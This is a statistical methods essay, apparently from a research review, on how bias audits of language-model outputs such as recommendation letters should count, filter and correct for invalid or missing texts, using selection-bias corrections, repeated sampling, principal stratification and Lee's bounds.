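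They tried four models. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) always produced a reasonable letter. The other three, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableLM, sometimes failed in one of three ways: they returned nothing, repeated themselves, or wrote something other than a letter. To remove these failures automatically, the researchers kept an output only if it

1. was not empty,
2. did not contain "long continuous strings", and
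3. contained the word "recommend".

Alpaca's letters passed 70.14% of the time, StableLM's 24.67% and Vicuna's 8.49%. The researchers then dropped StableLM and Vicuna and measured gender bias in all 6,028 letters from ChatGPT and the 4,228 from Alpaca that had passed.

Sampling error is a minor problem for these rates. Alpaca's denominator was evidently the full set of 6,028 biographies, since 4,228 is 70.14% of that number, and the 95% interval is about 69.0% to 71.3%. The generation settings may have affected the rates more. ChatGPT ran on its defaults, while the other three models had a limit of 512 new tokens and a strong penalty against repeating tokens, which can damage ordinary sentences. However, the researchers chose these settings by testing which gave the best output.

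The rules for judging validity are less reliable than the arithmetic. Requiring the term "recommend" would exclude a good letter centred on "I endorse Kelly for this post without reservation" and admit the refusal "I'm sorry, but I can't write a recommendation letter". In one of the paper's own examples of failure, the model wrote a few biographical sentences about an actress and then repeated the request for a "letter of recommendation" instead of fulfilling it. A program that searches for the string "recommend" would accept this text. A program that searches for "recommend" as a whole word would reject it, but would also reject a real letter whose only endorsement was "She has my highest recommendation".

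The second rule is hard to reproduce because the appendix does not say what counts as a long continuous string. Its example of repetition is the word "to" repeated many times, which a search for long stretches of text without a space would miss. No rule checks whether the letter is complete or about the right person. The 70.14% is therefore the share of outputs that passed three quick checks, and the share of usable letters could be higher or lower.

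The appendix does not report success rates by gender, which matter more for a study of bias than the overall rate. The filter removed 1,800 of Alpaca's letters. If it removed 900 for each gender, the validity gap was zero. It could also have kept every letter for men and only 1,214 of the 3,014 for women (40.3%), though this extreme is very unlikely. The published totals are consistent with both cases, and with any pair validity rate from 40.3% to 70.1%. The study's main test did not need complete pairs, however, because it compared group averages.

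The paper nevertheless reports the failure types, the rules, the rates for the dropped models and the number of letters kept. Later letter studies mostly report less. Wan and Chang ran 2,400 letter prompts on three models and limited two of them to 512 new tokens, but they mention no validity filter when describing their generation settings. Jung and colleagues reused the letter task with five runs per model. In their methods section, they explain how a program extracted questionnaire answers but give no comparable rule for letters.

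For Kaplan and colleagues, research assistants generated every letter by hand in a web browser, so they would probably have noticed a refusal. The article reports that the team regenerated four letters because of a misspelled name in the prompt, but its account of the procedure gives no count of refusals or other failures. Readers therefore can't tell whether there were none or whether the research assistants retried the prompt when one occurred.

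*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* used 30 pairs of prompts and one letter per prompt, and it reports neither a validity rule nor any failures. The model may well have produced no invalid letters, given how good it was by late 2025. But even if all 30 letters for each gender were valid, the true failure rate for each could still be nearly 10%.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and people

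Rule-based validity filters take little compute, and anyone can read them and rerun them with the same result, but they also repeat the same mistakes. A search for "I can't" can miss the same words typed with a curly apostrophe. The program that Yu and colleagues used looked first for an answer in a special box. If it found none, it took the last appearance of "no", "low", "medium" or "high" anywhere in the text. Under that rule, "There is no way to judge this" would count as a valid answer of "no", so the reported validity rate of 98.49% may be slightly too high.

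A trained classifier can recognise a letter that lacks the expected keyword, but it needs labelled examples, including enough failures to learn from, and testing on the task at hand. The classifier that Wan and colleagues trained to detect leadership language was only 66.49% accurate on the later test set by Wan and Chang. That task involved the content of sentences rather than the validity of letters, but a validity classifier might do no better.

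A judge model needs no training set and can apply a rule such as "Could the manager send this after five minutes of editing?" Its accuracy can depend on which model wrote the text. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) measured how well judges recognised correct answers to exam questions, on a scale from 0 (verdicts carry no information) to 1 (a perfect judge). On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. Telling a letter from a blank page is much easier than marking biology answers, so judges should be more accurate as validity filters. The researcher still has to check their accuracy separately on each model's output.

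Researchers usually test the other filters against human judgments, which are slow to collect. People disagree about borderline cases, so a study needs at least two readers and a way to settle differences. The readers should not know which group a letter belongs to. Replacing names and pronouns with neutral markers is usually enough to keep a reader from being stricter with Kelly's letters than with Joseph's.

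For most studies, it makes sense to combine methods. Rules can catch blank pages and obvious loops, a judge can sort the remaining texts, and people can check a random sample of both the texts the filter accepted and those it rejected. The rejected texts are easy to forget because they never appear in the results.

### When the filter makes more mistakes for one group

A filter that is right most of the time can still create a validity gap. Suppose a model writes valid letters for both groups exactly 90% of the time, and the filter wrongly passes 10% of invalid texts for both. The filter accepts 98% of the valid letters for men but only 88% of those for women, perhaps because the women's letters more often say "endorse" or "support" where the filter expects "recommend". The observed rates are

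$$\text{men: } 0.90 \times 0.98 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 89.2\%$$

$$\text{women: } 0.90 \times 0.88 + 0.10 \times 0.10 = 80.2\%$$

In 1,000 attempts per group, the filter discards 108 good letters for women and 18 for men, so the study would report a nine-point gap where none exists.

If the researcher knows how often the filter errs, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening recovers the true rate. Let $p$ be the observed rate, $q_1$ the share of valid texts that the filter accepts (its sensitivity) and $q_0$ the share of invalid texts that it rejects (its specificity). Then

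$$V = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This gives $(0.892 + 0.90 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.98 - 1) = 0.90$ for men and $(0.802 + 0.90 - 1)/(0.90 + 0.88 - 1) = 0.90$ for women, so the false gap disappears.

The formula needs a separate error rate for each group. If the researcher averages the two sensitivities and uses 93% for everyone, the corrected rates are 95.4% for men and 84.6% for women, a gap of 10.8 points, so the correction makes the error worse. Fiedler found the same problem when comparing models. In simulations where the judge was much more accurate for one model than for the other, correcting both with a single set of error rates gave a worse comparison than no correction. In one comparison on real exam questions, this method led to the wrong model being rated more accurate with high confidence.

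In practice, $q_1$ and $q_0$ are themselves estimates from a sample that people have checked by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate when people have checked $m_1$ valid and $m_0$ invalid texts:

$$\text{Var}(V) \approx \frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-V)^2\,\dfrac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0} + V^2\,\dfrac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}$$

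In one of their examples, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an unlimited number of machine-judged outputs, it takes about 200 hand-checked texts to get an interval less than ten points wide. Comparing groups requires more hand-checked texts. In the example above, with 1,000 attempts per group and hand checks of 100 valid and 100 invalid texts for each, the corrected gap is zero, but its margin is about 8.8 points either way, nearly as large as the false gap it replaced. Checking 400 valid texts per group instead of 100 reduces the margin to about 5.6 points, but at that stage it may be worth reading all the letters instead.

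Most of the uncertainty in this example comes from the valid letters, because they are 90% of the total and the filter's error on women's letters is large. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with about ten texts of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining checks. Nobody knows which texts are invalid before reading them, so with a true validity rate of 90%, finding 100 invalid texts at random means reading about 1,000. A researcher can find them faster among the outputs that the filter rejected, but must then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, or the filter will look less accurate on valid letters than it is.

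*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a different task, deciding whether two items from different reviewers of scientific papers are similar. In a hand-checked sample, the judge, GPT-5.4, recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these figures to correct rates across 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the judge's accuracy was constant across them. With only 70 similar pairs in the sample, the judge's sensitivity could be anywhere from about 77% to 93%, a range too wide to rule out a difference between groups as large as the one in the letter example.

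The correction recovers only the rate. It doesn't identify the 108 good letters that the filter discarded, so any score for leadership language still excludes them.

### Why each prompt needs several attempts

If a model writes a letter for Joseph but not for Kelly, the cause may be the name or the randomness of sampling, since a second attempt might have failed for Joseph too. Researchers can find out how often results vary by chance only by repeating the same prompt.

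Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often an agent's clinical decisions change when the patient description stays the same. They sent 16 invented cases to the agent ten times each and compared every pair of runs. The decision differed in 8.7% of these comparisons, a background rate they call the instability floor. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a judgement for which the agent had no criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

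Their pilot shows how easily it can pass for bias. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions compared with the reference description. Sending the reference description a second time changed 5 of 24. (The reworded prompt affected some of these comparisons as well, so the researchers draw no conclusion about bias from either number.)

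The same reasoning applies to letters, because each is either valid or invalid. For a single prompt, let $v_J$ and $v_K$ be the chances of a valid letter for Joseph and for Kelly. The chance that exactly one of them gets a valid letter is

$$d = \frac{2v_J(1-v_J) + 2v_K(1-v_K)}{2} + (v_J - v_K)^2$$

The first term is the average of the two floors, and the second is what the name adds. If both chances are 90%, 18% of pairs will split even though the name makes no difference. If Kelly's chance is 80% instead, the average floor is 25% and the name adds only one point, for a total of 26%. A real ten-point gap therefore barely raises the share of pairs that split above the average floor, so a share close to the floor is not evidence of equal treatment.

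The direction of the splits is much more informative. If the name makes no difference, a split pair is equally likely to favour Joseph or Kelly. In the earlier example, 12 pairs favoured Joseph and two favoured Kelly, and a result at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. This is the exact McNemar test, which needs only one attempt per name for each prompt, provided there are enough independent prompts. It can miss gaps that favour Joseph on some prompts and Kelly on others, because they cancel out.

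Researchers need to run each prompt several times to find out which ones cause problems. In the main clinical experiment, 75 of the 96 combinations of case and decision gave the same result in all ten runs, so the instability came from the other 21. Failed letters may also be concentrated in a minority of prompts. With one attempt per name, a biography that always fails for Kelly can look the same as one that fails half the time for both names. Researchers should repeat each prompt for both names in random order, because a hosted model can change during the study.

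Even a fairly large number of repeats may not give stable results for every measure. Kaplan and colleagues generated 100 letters for "James" from one prompt and divided them into four batches of 25. The amount of variation in word count and in 12 of their language measures differed significantly between batches.

Setting the temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, does not always remove the need for repeated runs. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it removed all disagreement between runs for three of four models running on their own computer. The fourth still varied slightly, and results from a model hosted by an outside provider differed in 2.3% of comparisons. Testing at temperature zero can also give a misleading validity rate. If a model refuses Kelly's request 40% of the time in normal use and otherwise writes the letter, a test at temperature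 zero might find no refusals.

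## How often current models produce unusable output

Wan and colleagues reported validity rates for reference letters in 2023, and models have become much better at following instructions since then. A reader could reasonably object that recent models nearly always write the letter, so counting failures has little point.

The objection is right for some models. Suppose a researcher makes the same number of attempts for each of two groups, and the model's overall validity rate $V$ is at least 50%. The gap between the groups' validity rates is largest when every failure falls on one group, in which case it equals $2(1-V)$. If $V$ is 99.9%, the gap is at most 0.2 percentage points, which is too small to affect most comparisons. If $V$ is 93%, the gap could be as large as 14 points.

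Evidence from 2026 covers both text and labels. Before the Swedish election, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén et al., 2026) had six models write essays, speeches, press releases and other texts about political issues. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray et al., 2026) asked 17 models to explain points of language and literature, such as a reply with two possible meanings. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs et al., 2026) asked ten models political questions, which they answered sometimes in their own words and sometimes with a rating from one to five. Three studies discussed earlier mainly needed a label, a number or a choice: *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* and the benchmark of responsibility and blame by Yu and colleagues.

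| Task | Models | Attempts | What counted as valid | Overall rate | Lowest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political texts in Swedish (Bruinsma and colleagues) | 6 | 148,302 | Any text | 98.7% | 93.0% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Explanations of language and literature (Foster and colleagues) | 17 | 36,227 | Any readable text | 97.6% | 64.5% (Ministral 3 14B Reasoning) |
| Political answers in the model's own words (Macmillan-Scott and colleagues) | 10 | About 23,000 | An answer that a judge could score, after retries | 100% | 100% |
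| Political ratings for users with a stated biography (Macmillan-Scott and colleagues) | 9 | 2,700 user profiles per model, each with several questions | A rating, after retries | About 93% | 59% (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) |
| Pain ratings and drug decisions (*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*) | 17, in 24 configurations | 58,080 | A permitted value in every field | 99.9% | 98.2% (qwen3.6 35B with reasoning) |
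| Choosing a physician (*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*) | 7 | 40,068 | A listed physician, within three tries | About 99.3% | About 96% (Mistral 7B) |
| Judging responsibility and blame (Yu and colleagues) | 32 | About 978,000 | A recognisable label | 98.49% | Between 51.7% and 98.49% |

The rates are not directly comparable because their definitions differ. The average for political ratings also excludes a tenth model, Falcon 3, which ran so slowly on the researchers' own hardware that they collected only 4% of its answers. The missing answers reflect incomplete data collection rather than model failures.

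The range in the last row shows that an average can reveal little about individual models. If 32 models answer equally many questions, an average of 98.49% could mean that every model fails 1.5% of the time, or that one model fails 48.3% of the time and the other 31 never fail.

### A few models account for most failures

In the studies that break failures down by model, a single model produced most of them. DeepSeek V4 Pro produced 1,720 of the 1,952 blank outputs in the Swedish study, or 88%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral Large and the ChatGPT model produced none. In the second run of the literary benchmark, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning accounted for 757 of the 860 failures, also 88%, and 13 of the 17 models had no failures.

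All 70 invalid responses in the pain audit came from 5 of the 24 configurations, all with reasoning switched on or set to high effort. In the physician audit, about two thirds of the failures came from Mistral 7B in a single condition, which repeated questions from the main test five times. Mistral had no failures in the main test, so something in the setup of the repeated condition may have caused them, but the audit does not identify what.

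The average rate of usable output depends heavily on which models a study includes. The 99.3% rate for choosing a physician excludes deepseek-r1:7b, which gave no usable responses in the pilot. If the researchers had included it and it had kept failing, the rate would have been about 87%. Most of the other models in that audit are small and dated. The researchers separately tested four newer Claude models on 50 choices each and got a usable answer every time, but with only 50 attempts per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%.

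Claude Fable 5 scored highest on the literary benchmark but did not return a usable answer to every question. In the first run, it returned nothing for six questions, including one that asked for a linguistic analysis of a nonsense sentence. The records contain no explanation for these six failures. In the second run, a content filter blocked 47 of its 2,131 answers.

The objection therefore holds for most of the models in these studies, but it is badly wrong about a few. A researcher has to count unusable outputs to tell which kind of model they have, and counting the blank ones takes a line or two of code.

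### When reasoning uses up the answer budget

In many of the failures, the model used up its token limit on reasoning, as deepseek-r1:7b did in the pilot of *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*. That result provides little evidence about whether the model could choose a physician if given a higher limit.

Models run out of tokens less often with a much larger limit, but some still do. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, hosted models had a limit of 600 tokens when answering directly and 6,000 with reasoning on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 1,326 tokens on average when reasoning, less than a quarter of the limit, but still ran out in 46 of 3,120 attempts. GLM-4.6 ran out six times with reasoning on. Neither model produced any invalid responses with reasoning off.

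The blank Swedish texts probably have the same explanation. The provider marked 1,719 of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1,720 blank texts as having reached the length limit, which could hardly happen unless something other than the text used the tokens. Bruinsma and colleagues allowed each model 1,024 tokens, plus 128 for Gemini's reasoning. Someone using DeepSeek to write an essay may well have a higher limit, and the 93.0% would then understate how often they get an essay.

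Their software retried failed requests but recorded blank answers as completed, so the researchers found the blanks only in a later audit. They recommend retrying blanks in future. Since they ran every model at temperature zero, a retry would probably run out again unless they also raised the limit.

A higher token limit does not fix every missing answer. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's limit for ratings from 15 to 150 tokens, and it made no difference. In the pain audit, qwen3.6 35B returned an empty answer 13 times after it had finished reasoning.

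Other settings matter as well. In the first run of the literary benchmark, at a temperature of 1, Ministral 3 14B Reasoning returned text for all 236 questions. In the second run, with reworded questions and a temperature of 0, 35.5% of its outputs contained no readable answer. The lower temperature is a plausible cause, but Foster and colleagues also changed the wording and did not test the two changes separately.

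How the researchers treated these failures also changed which version of Ministral looked better. When failures scored zero in the second run, an AI judge gave the Reasoning version 19.3% of the available marks and the Instruct version 27.9%. When the researchers excluded the failures, Reasoning led by 29.8% to 28.3% on the remaining 199 questions. But in the first run, where neither version left any blanks, human judges put Instruct ahead by 34.9% to 29.7%. The remaining answers in the second run may have made the Reasoning version look better than it was, though the two runs also used different judges.

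### Why rates for labels do not carry over to documents

A high validity rate on a label task is weak evidence that a model will produce usable reference letters. A label is short, and software can restrict a model to the permitted answers. The pain audit did this for most of its requests, partly because its smallest model had left out a required field in an early trial. The same software could require text in a field called "letter" but couldn't ensure that the text was a usable letter.

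A low rate of valid answers on a label task doesn't mean a model will have a low rate on free-text tasks either. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a rating for only 59% of the questions that came with a user's biography. Most of its other replies gave an overview of the issue without choosing a rating, which is invalid for that task but may be perfectly good as a piece of writing. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked for answers in the model's own words, all ten models, including Gemini, had complete results.

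The Swedish study is closer to the letter example, because its 77 kinds of request include letters to the editor, opinion pieces and policy briefs. But its definition of validity requires only that the model returned something, which is the first of the six tests for a letter. The study counted refusals and cut-off texts as eligible.

A stricter estimate, calculated from its figures, counts refusals as invalid. This lowers the overall rate from 98.7% to 97.8%, and DeepSeek's from 93.0% to about 90.3%. An AI classifier labelled 1,301 of the 146,350 eligible texts as refusals, including 2.9% of DeepSeek's, but the researchers had not yet finished checking the classifier against human readers.

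Excluding cut-off texts would lower the rates further, perhaps by a lot. One of the 77 requests was for a 1,000-word text, and each model received it 321 times. A thousand words of Swedish would almost certainly exceed the 1,024-token limit, so a model could finish only by writing less than the user asked for. The requests for a research paper and a long manifesto probably had the same problem.

A set of outputs with no blanks can still contain very little useful work. Foster and colleagues included two base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Both returned text for every question in the second run, but the AI judge gave them less than 8% of the available marks. Some of those answers were presumably poor attempts at the task and others were not attempts at all, but counting blanks does not distinguish between the two.

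### Whether the failures fall on one group

None of these rates shows whether a model fails more often for Kelly than for Joseph, because the Swedish requests and the literary questions did not vary a person's sex or race.

The pain audit did vary both, and its test found no sign that failures depended on the patient. For each case and random seed, the researchers shuffled the failures among the eight patient identities (men and women of four races). They did this 20,000 times and compared the real pattern with the shuffled ones. Because they shuffled only within a case, a case where the model failed for every patient could not be mistaken for bias against one of them.

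They ran the test separately for each combination of configuration, case set and cue that had any failures. Among the six combinations with at least three failures, the smallest p-value was 0.28, so the failures were no more uneven across identities than chance would often produce. The small number of failures weakens the test, but it also limits how much harm an uneven pattern could do. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with reasoning had 390 attempts for each identity, so even if all 46 of its failures had fallen on one identity, 88% of the attempts for that identity would still have been valid.

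After retries, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's political ratings were missing for 47% of prompts from users described as conservative and 37% of those from users described as liberal. Using every available rating, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues estimated that the model's answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 1.06 points on the five-point scale. The estimate fell to 0.90 when they kept only matched cases, where ratings were available for the same question and an otherwise identical user under the different political labels. They excluded Gemini from all their results on user biographies because matching could not show what the missing ratings would have been.

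## How discarding invalid texts distorts differences between groups

Few studies leave out a whole model, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did with Gemini. Studies of generated documents more often discard only a model's invalid texts and compare the groups' average scores on the rest. This complete-case comparison can misstate the difference between groups even when the scoring is perfect.

A model reads the name before it starts writing, so the name can affect whether it produces a letter at all. A filter that runs on the finished texts can therefore remove the text for Joseph and keep the one for Kelly from the same biography, or the reverse. If a researcher instead drops biographies with too few facts before inserting any names, both versions disappear, which can't favour either of them.

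The name may also affect which texts fail. This seems to have happened in *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026), where the filter removed far more responses about one nationality than about another. Whatever makes a text fail may also affect its score. A biography with few facts gives the model little to write about, so the model may be more likely to refuse or get stuck in a loop, and any letter it does produce probably has fewer sentences about leadership. Medical trials have the same difficulty when patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* uses the example of age, which affects both survival and survivors' quality of life.

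When all of this holds, the remaining letters for women and for men may describe different candidates. A difference in average score may then come from who the candidates are rather than from how the model writes about them.

### An example with 100 biographies

Suppose a researcher has 100 biographies, of which 50 are strong and 50 are thin. Any letter based on a strong biography scores 0.8 for leadership language, and any letter based on a thin one scores 0.4, whatever the name. The model's wording is therefore completely even-handed. It writes all 100 letters for men. For women, it writes all 50 letters from strong biographies but only 25 from thin ones. The averages of the surviving letters are

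$$\bar{s}_m = \frac{50 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.4}{100} = 0.60 \qquad \bar{s}_w = \frac{50 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 0.4}{75} = 0.667$$

Women look favoured by 0.067, although 25 of them received no letter. The difference comes entirely from the mix of biographies. Two thirds of the women's letters come from strong biographies, compared with half of the men's. Multiplying that difference of one sixth by the 0.4 difference between letters from strong and thin biographies gives 0.067.

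Discarding invalid letters can hide a real bias in wording in the same way. If every woman's letter scored 0.05 less than the man's letter from the same biography, the women's average would be 0.617, still above 0.60. The study would report a slight advantage for women, although the model wrote weaker letters for 75 women and no valid letters for the other 25. If the model instead failed on 25 of the women's strong biographies, with no bias in wording, the women's average would be 0.533, and the study would report a bias against women that the letters don't contain.

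In the original example, the result depends heavily on what the researcher does about the 25 missing letters.

| Treatment of the missing letters | Women | Men | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them and average the rest | 0.667 | 0.600 | +0.067 |
| Keep only pairs with two valid letters | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 |
| Score each missing letter as zero | 0.500 | 0.600 | −0.100 |

The valid pairs measure the difference in wording correctly, but they leave out the 25 women. Scoring missing letters as zero includes them. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) describes the equivalent in medicine, an outcome that combines death with quality of life, as a well-defined effect that mixes two different effects. Here, a gap of −0.10 could come from 25 missing letters or from 100 letters that each score 0.10 lower.

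### When dropping invalid texts does no harm

A complete-case comparison of wording is sound if the name does not affect which biographies produce a letter. The letters compared then come from the same biographies for both groups, even if many biographies produce no letter.

Equal validity rates do not establish this. Suppose the model fails on 25 thin biographies for women and 25 strong ones for men. Both groups have a validity rate of 75%, but the valid letters average 0.667 for women and 0.533 for men. The content gap of 0.133 is twice as large as in the original example.

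The comparison also works if failures are unrelated to the score. If a server fault had destroyed 25 of the women's letters at random, the remaining letters would still be about half strong and half thin, and their average score would be close to 0.60. The estimate would be less precise, but not systematically too high or too low.

Finally, some questions are only about the letters that exist. An employer who received all 175 letters would read slightly more leadership language, on average, in the women's. This difference accurately describes those letters, but it doesn't measure how changing the name affects a letter.

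In one experiment in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about people in short texts that differed only in the name. Törnberg dropped answers that a program could not read as yes or no, and argued that this does not bias the results unless refusals are correlated with the answer. Overall, 97.8% of the answers were usable, but only 69.6% of those from Claude Haiku 4.5 were.

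The condition is right, but it is hard to tell whether it held for the models with many missing answers. Törnberg attributes these to the strict output format in the discussion of missing data, but a note to the list of models attributes them to safety filters on questions about negative attributes, such as whether a person is lazy or has been in prison. A formatting problem could well be unrelated to the answers, while a safety filter probably removes the questions where a stereotype would matter most. Each request contained 30 pairs of texts, so a model that refused a whole request would have lost the answers for both names in each pair. That would protect the comparison between names, but not the coverage of the negative questions.

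### The dispute over police records

Researchers studying racial bias in American policing have argued about the same problem. Police records cover only the people officers stopped. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, point out that if officers need more reason to stop a white person, the white people in the records will tend to pose a greater threat than the minorities in the records. Comparing how much force the police used on each group can then understate bias against minorities, or even suggest bias against white people.

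The distortion can be large. For New York between 2003 and 2013, an analysis that ignored bias in whom police stopped implied that they had handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. After correcting for bias in the stops, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo put the number at about 56,000, though they warn that their correction depends on assumptions that are hard to verify.

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* that a comparison after selection can still be sound if a condition they call subset ignorability holds. Roughly, among selected people with the same recorded facts, race must be unrelated to how each person would be treated as a member of either race. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that records shaped by biased stops can lead to drastic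 underestimates of discrimination.

Both sides are partly right about letters. In the example, a researcher who recorded which biographies were strong could compare the groups' letters separately for strong and thin biographies, and would correctly find no difference in wording. Without that record, the comparison fails. A letter study also has an advantage over police records, which omit the people whom officers saw but did not stop. A researcher who sent 100 requests knows exactly how many letters are missing and which biographies they were for.

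Letters are also a harder case than police stops because a missing letter has no leadership score. By contrast, as Knox and colleagues note, the force used on a person whom the police did not stop is zero, which is a real value.

### Four types of candidate

In 2002, the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a way to handle outcomes that exist for only some people. They sort people by what would happen to them under each treatment, not by what did happen. For letters, the two treatments are a man's name and a woman's name on the same biography. Candidates then fall into four types, depending on whether the letter would be valid under both names, only the man's, only the woman's, or neither.

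| Valid letter with a man's name | Valid letter with a woman's name | Number in the example | Difference in wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 75 | Exists |
| Yes | No | 25 | No woman's letter to score |
| No | Yes | 0 | No man's letter to score |
| No | No | 0 | No letter to score |

The content gap is a difference between two scores, so for an individual candidate it is defined only when both letters exist. For the other three types, at least one letter does not exist and so has no score. A better classifier or a larger sample would not supply the missing scores.

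Rubin (2006) explains the idea in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* with a trial of a drug meant to improve quality of life. If a patient would die without the drug, there is no quality of life without it to compare against. The drug's effect on quality of life therefore exists only for patients who would survive both with and without it. *Estimating the palliative effect of percutaneous endoscopic gastrostomy in an observational registry*, a study of feeding tubes, labels the same four types LL, LD, DL and DD, for living or dying with and without the tube.

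Sorting candidates this way is useful because the name on a particular request does not change a candidate's type. A biography that works under both names belongs to that type whether the researcher sends it as Joseph's or as Kelly's. *Principal Stratification*, a set of lecture slides, states that any comparison within one type is therefore a causal effect. A comparison of only the candidates whose letters came back need not be one, because the name may have affected which letters came back. In the example, the women's 75 letters are all for candidates who get a letter under either name, while the men's 100 also include 25 for candidates who get one only as men. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) similarly explains that when treatment affects survival in a trial, comparing survivors means comparing two populations, and the result need not be a causal effect in either.

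### Lee's bounds

A researcher who has sent every biography under both names can count the four types directly. Often the data are less complete: a study may have used each biography with only one name, or a published paper may give only each group's validity rate and distribution of scores.

*Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (Lee, 2008) shows what researchers can still learn from such data. The paper examines whether Job Corps, an American training programme for disadvantaged young people, raised wages. Applicants' access to the programme was random, so those who could enrol and those who could not were comparable at the start. But only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job.

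Suppose the researcher in the example has scores for 75 women's letters and 100 men's letters but can't link any letter to its biography. Lee's method assumes monotonicity, which means that the name can affect validity in only one direction. Here, no biography may produce a letter for a woman and fail for a man. All 75 women's letters must then be for candidates who get a letter under either name. The men's letters include 75 for that type of candidate and 25 for candidates who get a letter only as men. The share of men's letters to remove is

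$$p = \frac{V_m - V_w}{V_m} = \frac{1.00 - 0.75}{1.00} = 0.25$$

The researcher doesn't know which 25 letters these are, so the method tries both extremes. If they are the 25 lowest-scoring letters, the remaining men's letters average

$$\frac{50 \times 0.8 + 25 \times 0.4}{75} = 0.667$$

which equals the women's average. If they are the 25 highest-scoring letters, the remaining ones average

$$\frac{25 \times 0.8 + 50 \times 0.4}{75} = 0.533$$

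For candidates who get a letter under either name, the difference (women minus men) is therefore between 0 and 0.133. The true difference is 0 because all the letters missing for women were thin. The complete-case figure of 0.067 is the midpoint of the range.

In the version where every woman's letter scores 0.05 less than the corresponding man's, the complete-case comparison put women slightly ahead. Lee's bounds run from −0.05 to 0.083, so they also include the true penalty here, but they don't identify which value in that range is correct.

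The bounds are estimates, so a real study should add a margin for sampling error at both ends. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) gives a simple way to do this, which is to subtract a multiple of the standard error from the lower bound and add the same multiple to the upper bound. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is about 1.64 rather than the usual 1.96, because when the bounds are far apart the true value can't be close to both, so only one end is likely to miss it.

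### Is monotonicity believable?

In the example, monotonicity must hold because men received all 100 letters. If both groups have failures, it has to be assumed. That assumption may be reasonable for a model that is a little more cautious about women whatever the biography, but it would be wrong for a model that refuses to recommend women for security work and men for childcare.

Lee calls the assumption fundamentally untestable with data of this kind, since each person either had access to the programme or didn't. Researchers who study language models can gather more evidence about it because they can send the same biography under both names as often as they like. In the earlier example of 100 counterfactual pairs, 12 produced a letter only for Joseph and two only for Kelly. Taken literally, those two pairs violate the assumption, but they may result from random sampling.

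The bounds still hold despite that kind of bad luck if each biography is at least as likely to produce a letter for a man as for a woman. They then apply to an average that gives more weight to biographies with a higher chance of producing a letter for a woman. Repeated attempts can show whether any biography is clearly more likely to produce a letter for a woman than for a man.

### Bounds without the assumption

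Now suppose the model also fails on ten thin biographies for men, which leaves 90 men's letters and 75 women's. Under the monotonicity assumption, Lee's method removes 15 of the men's letters and gives a range from 0 to 0.08.

Without monotonicity, the ten biographies that failed for men could all have worked for women. In that case only 65 candidates would get a letter under both names. The researcher therefore has to cut both groups down to 65 letters, removing 25 of the men's and ten of the women's. Removing the women's highest-scoring letters and the men's lowest gives the lower bound, and the reverse gives the upper:

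$$0.646 - 0.708 = -0.062 \qquad 0.708 - 0.554 = 0.154$$

The range is nearly three times as wide as before and no longer shows which group has the stronger letters. Lee credits this approach to Zhang and Rubin (2003) and notes that it works only if the two validity rates add up to more than 100%. Otherwise, there may be no candidates who get a valid letter under both names.

This gives a good reason to exclude some models from a comparison. Because Wan and colleagues sent equal numbers of requests for men and women, the two groups' rates add up to twice the overall rate. For the two models they dropped, StableLM and Vicuna, the sums are about 49% and 17%, which are too low for the surviving letters to put any limit on the content gap from group totals alone. Alpaca's rates add up to about 140%, which is enough to produce bounds, but if the two groups' rates were equal, the researchers would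 have to remove about 43% of each group's valid letters at each extreme.

An older method fills in the missing scores instead of removing letters. Lee attributes its general form to Horowitz and Manski (2000). The researcher gives every missing letter the lowest possible score, then the highest. Leadership share runs from 0 to 1, so in the original example the women's average over all 100 biographies could be from 0.50 to 0.75. The difference (women minus men) could therefore be from −0.10 to 0.15.

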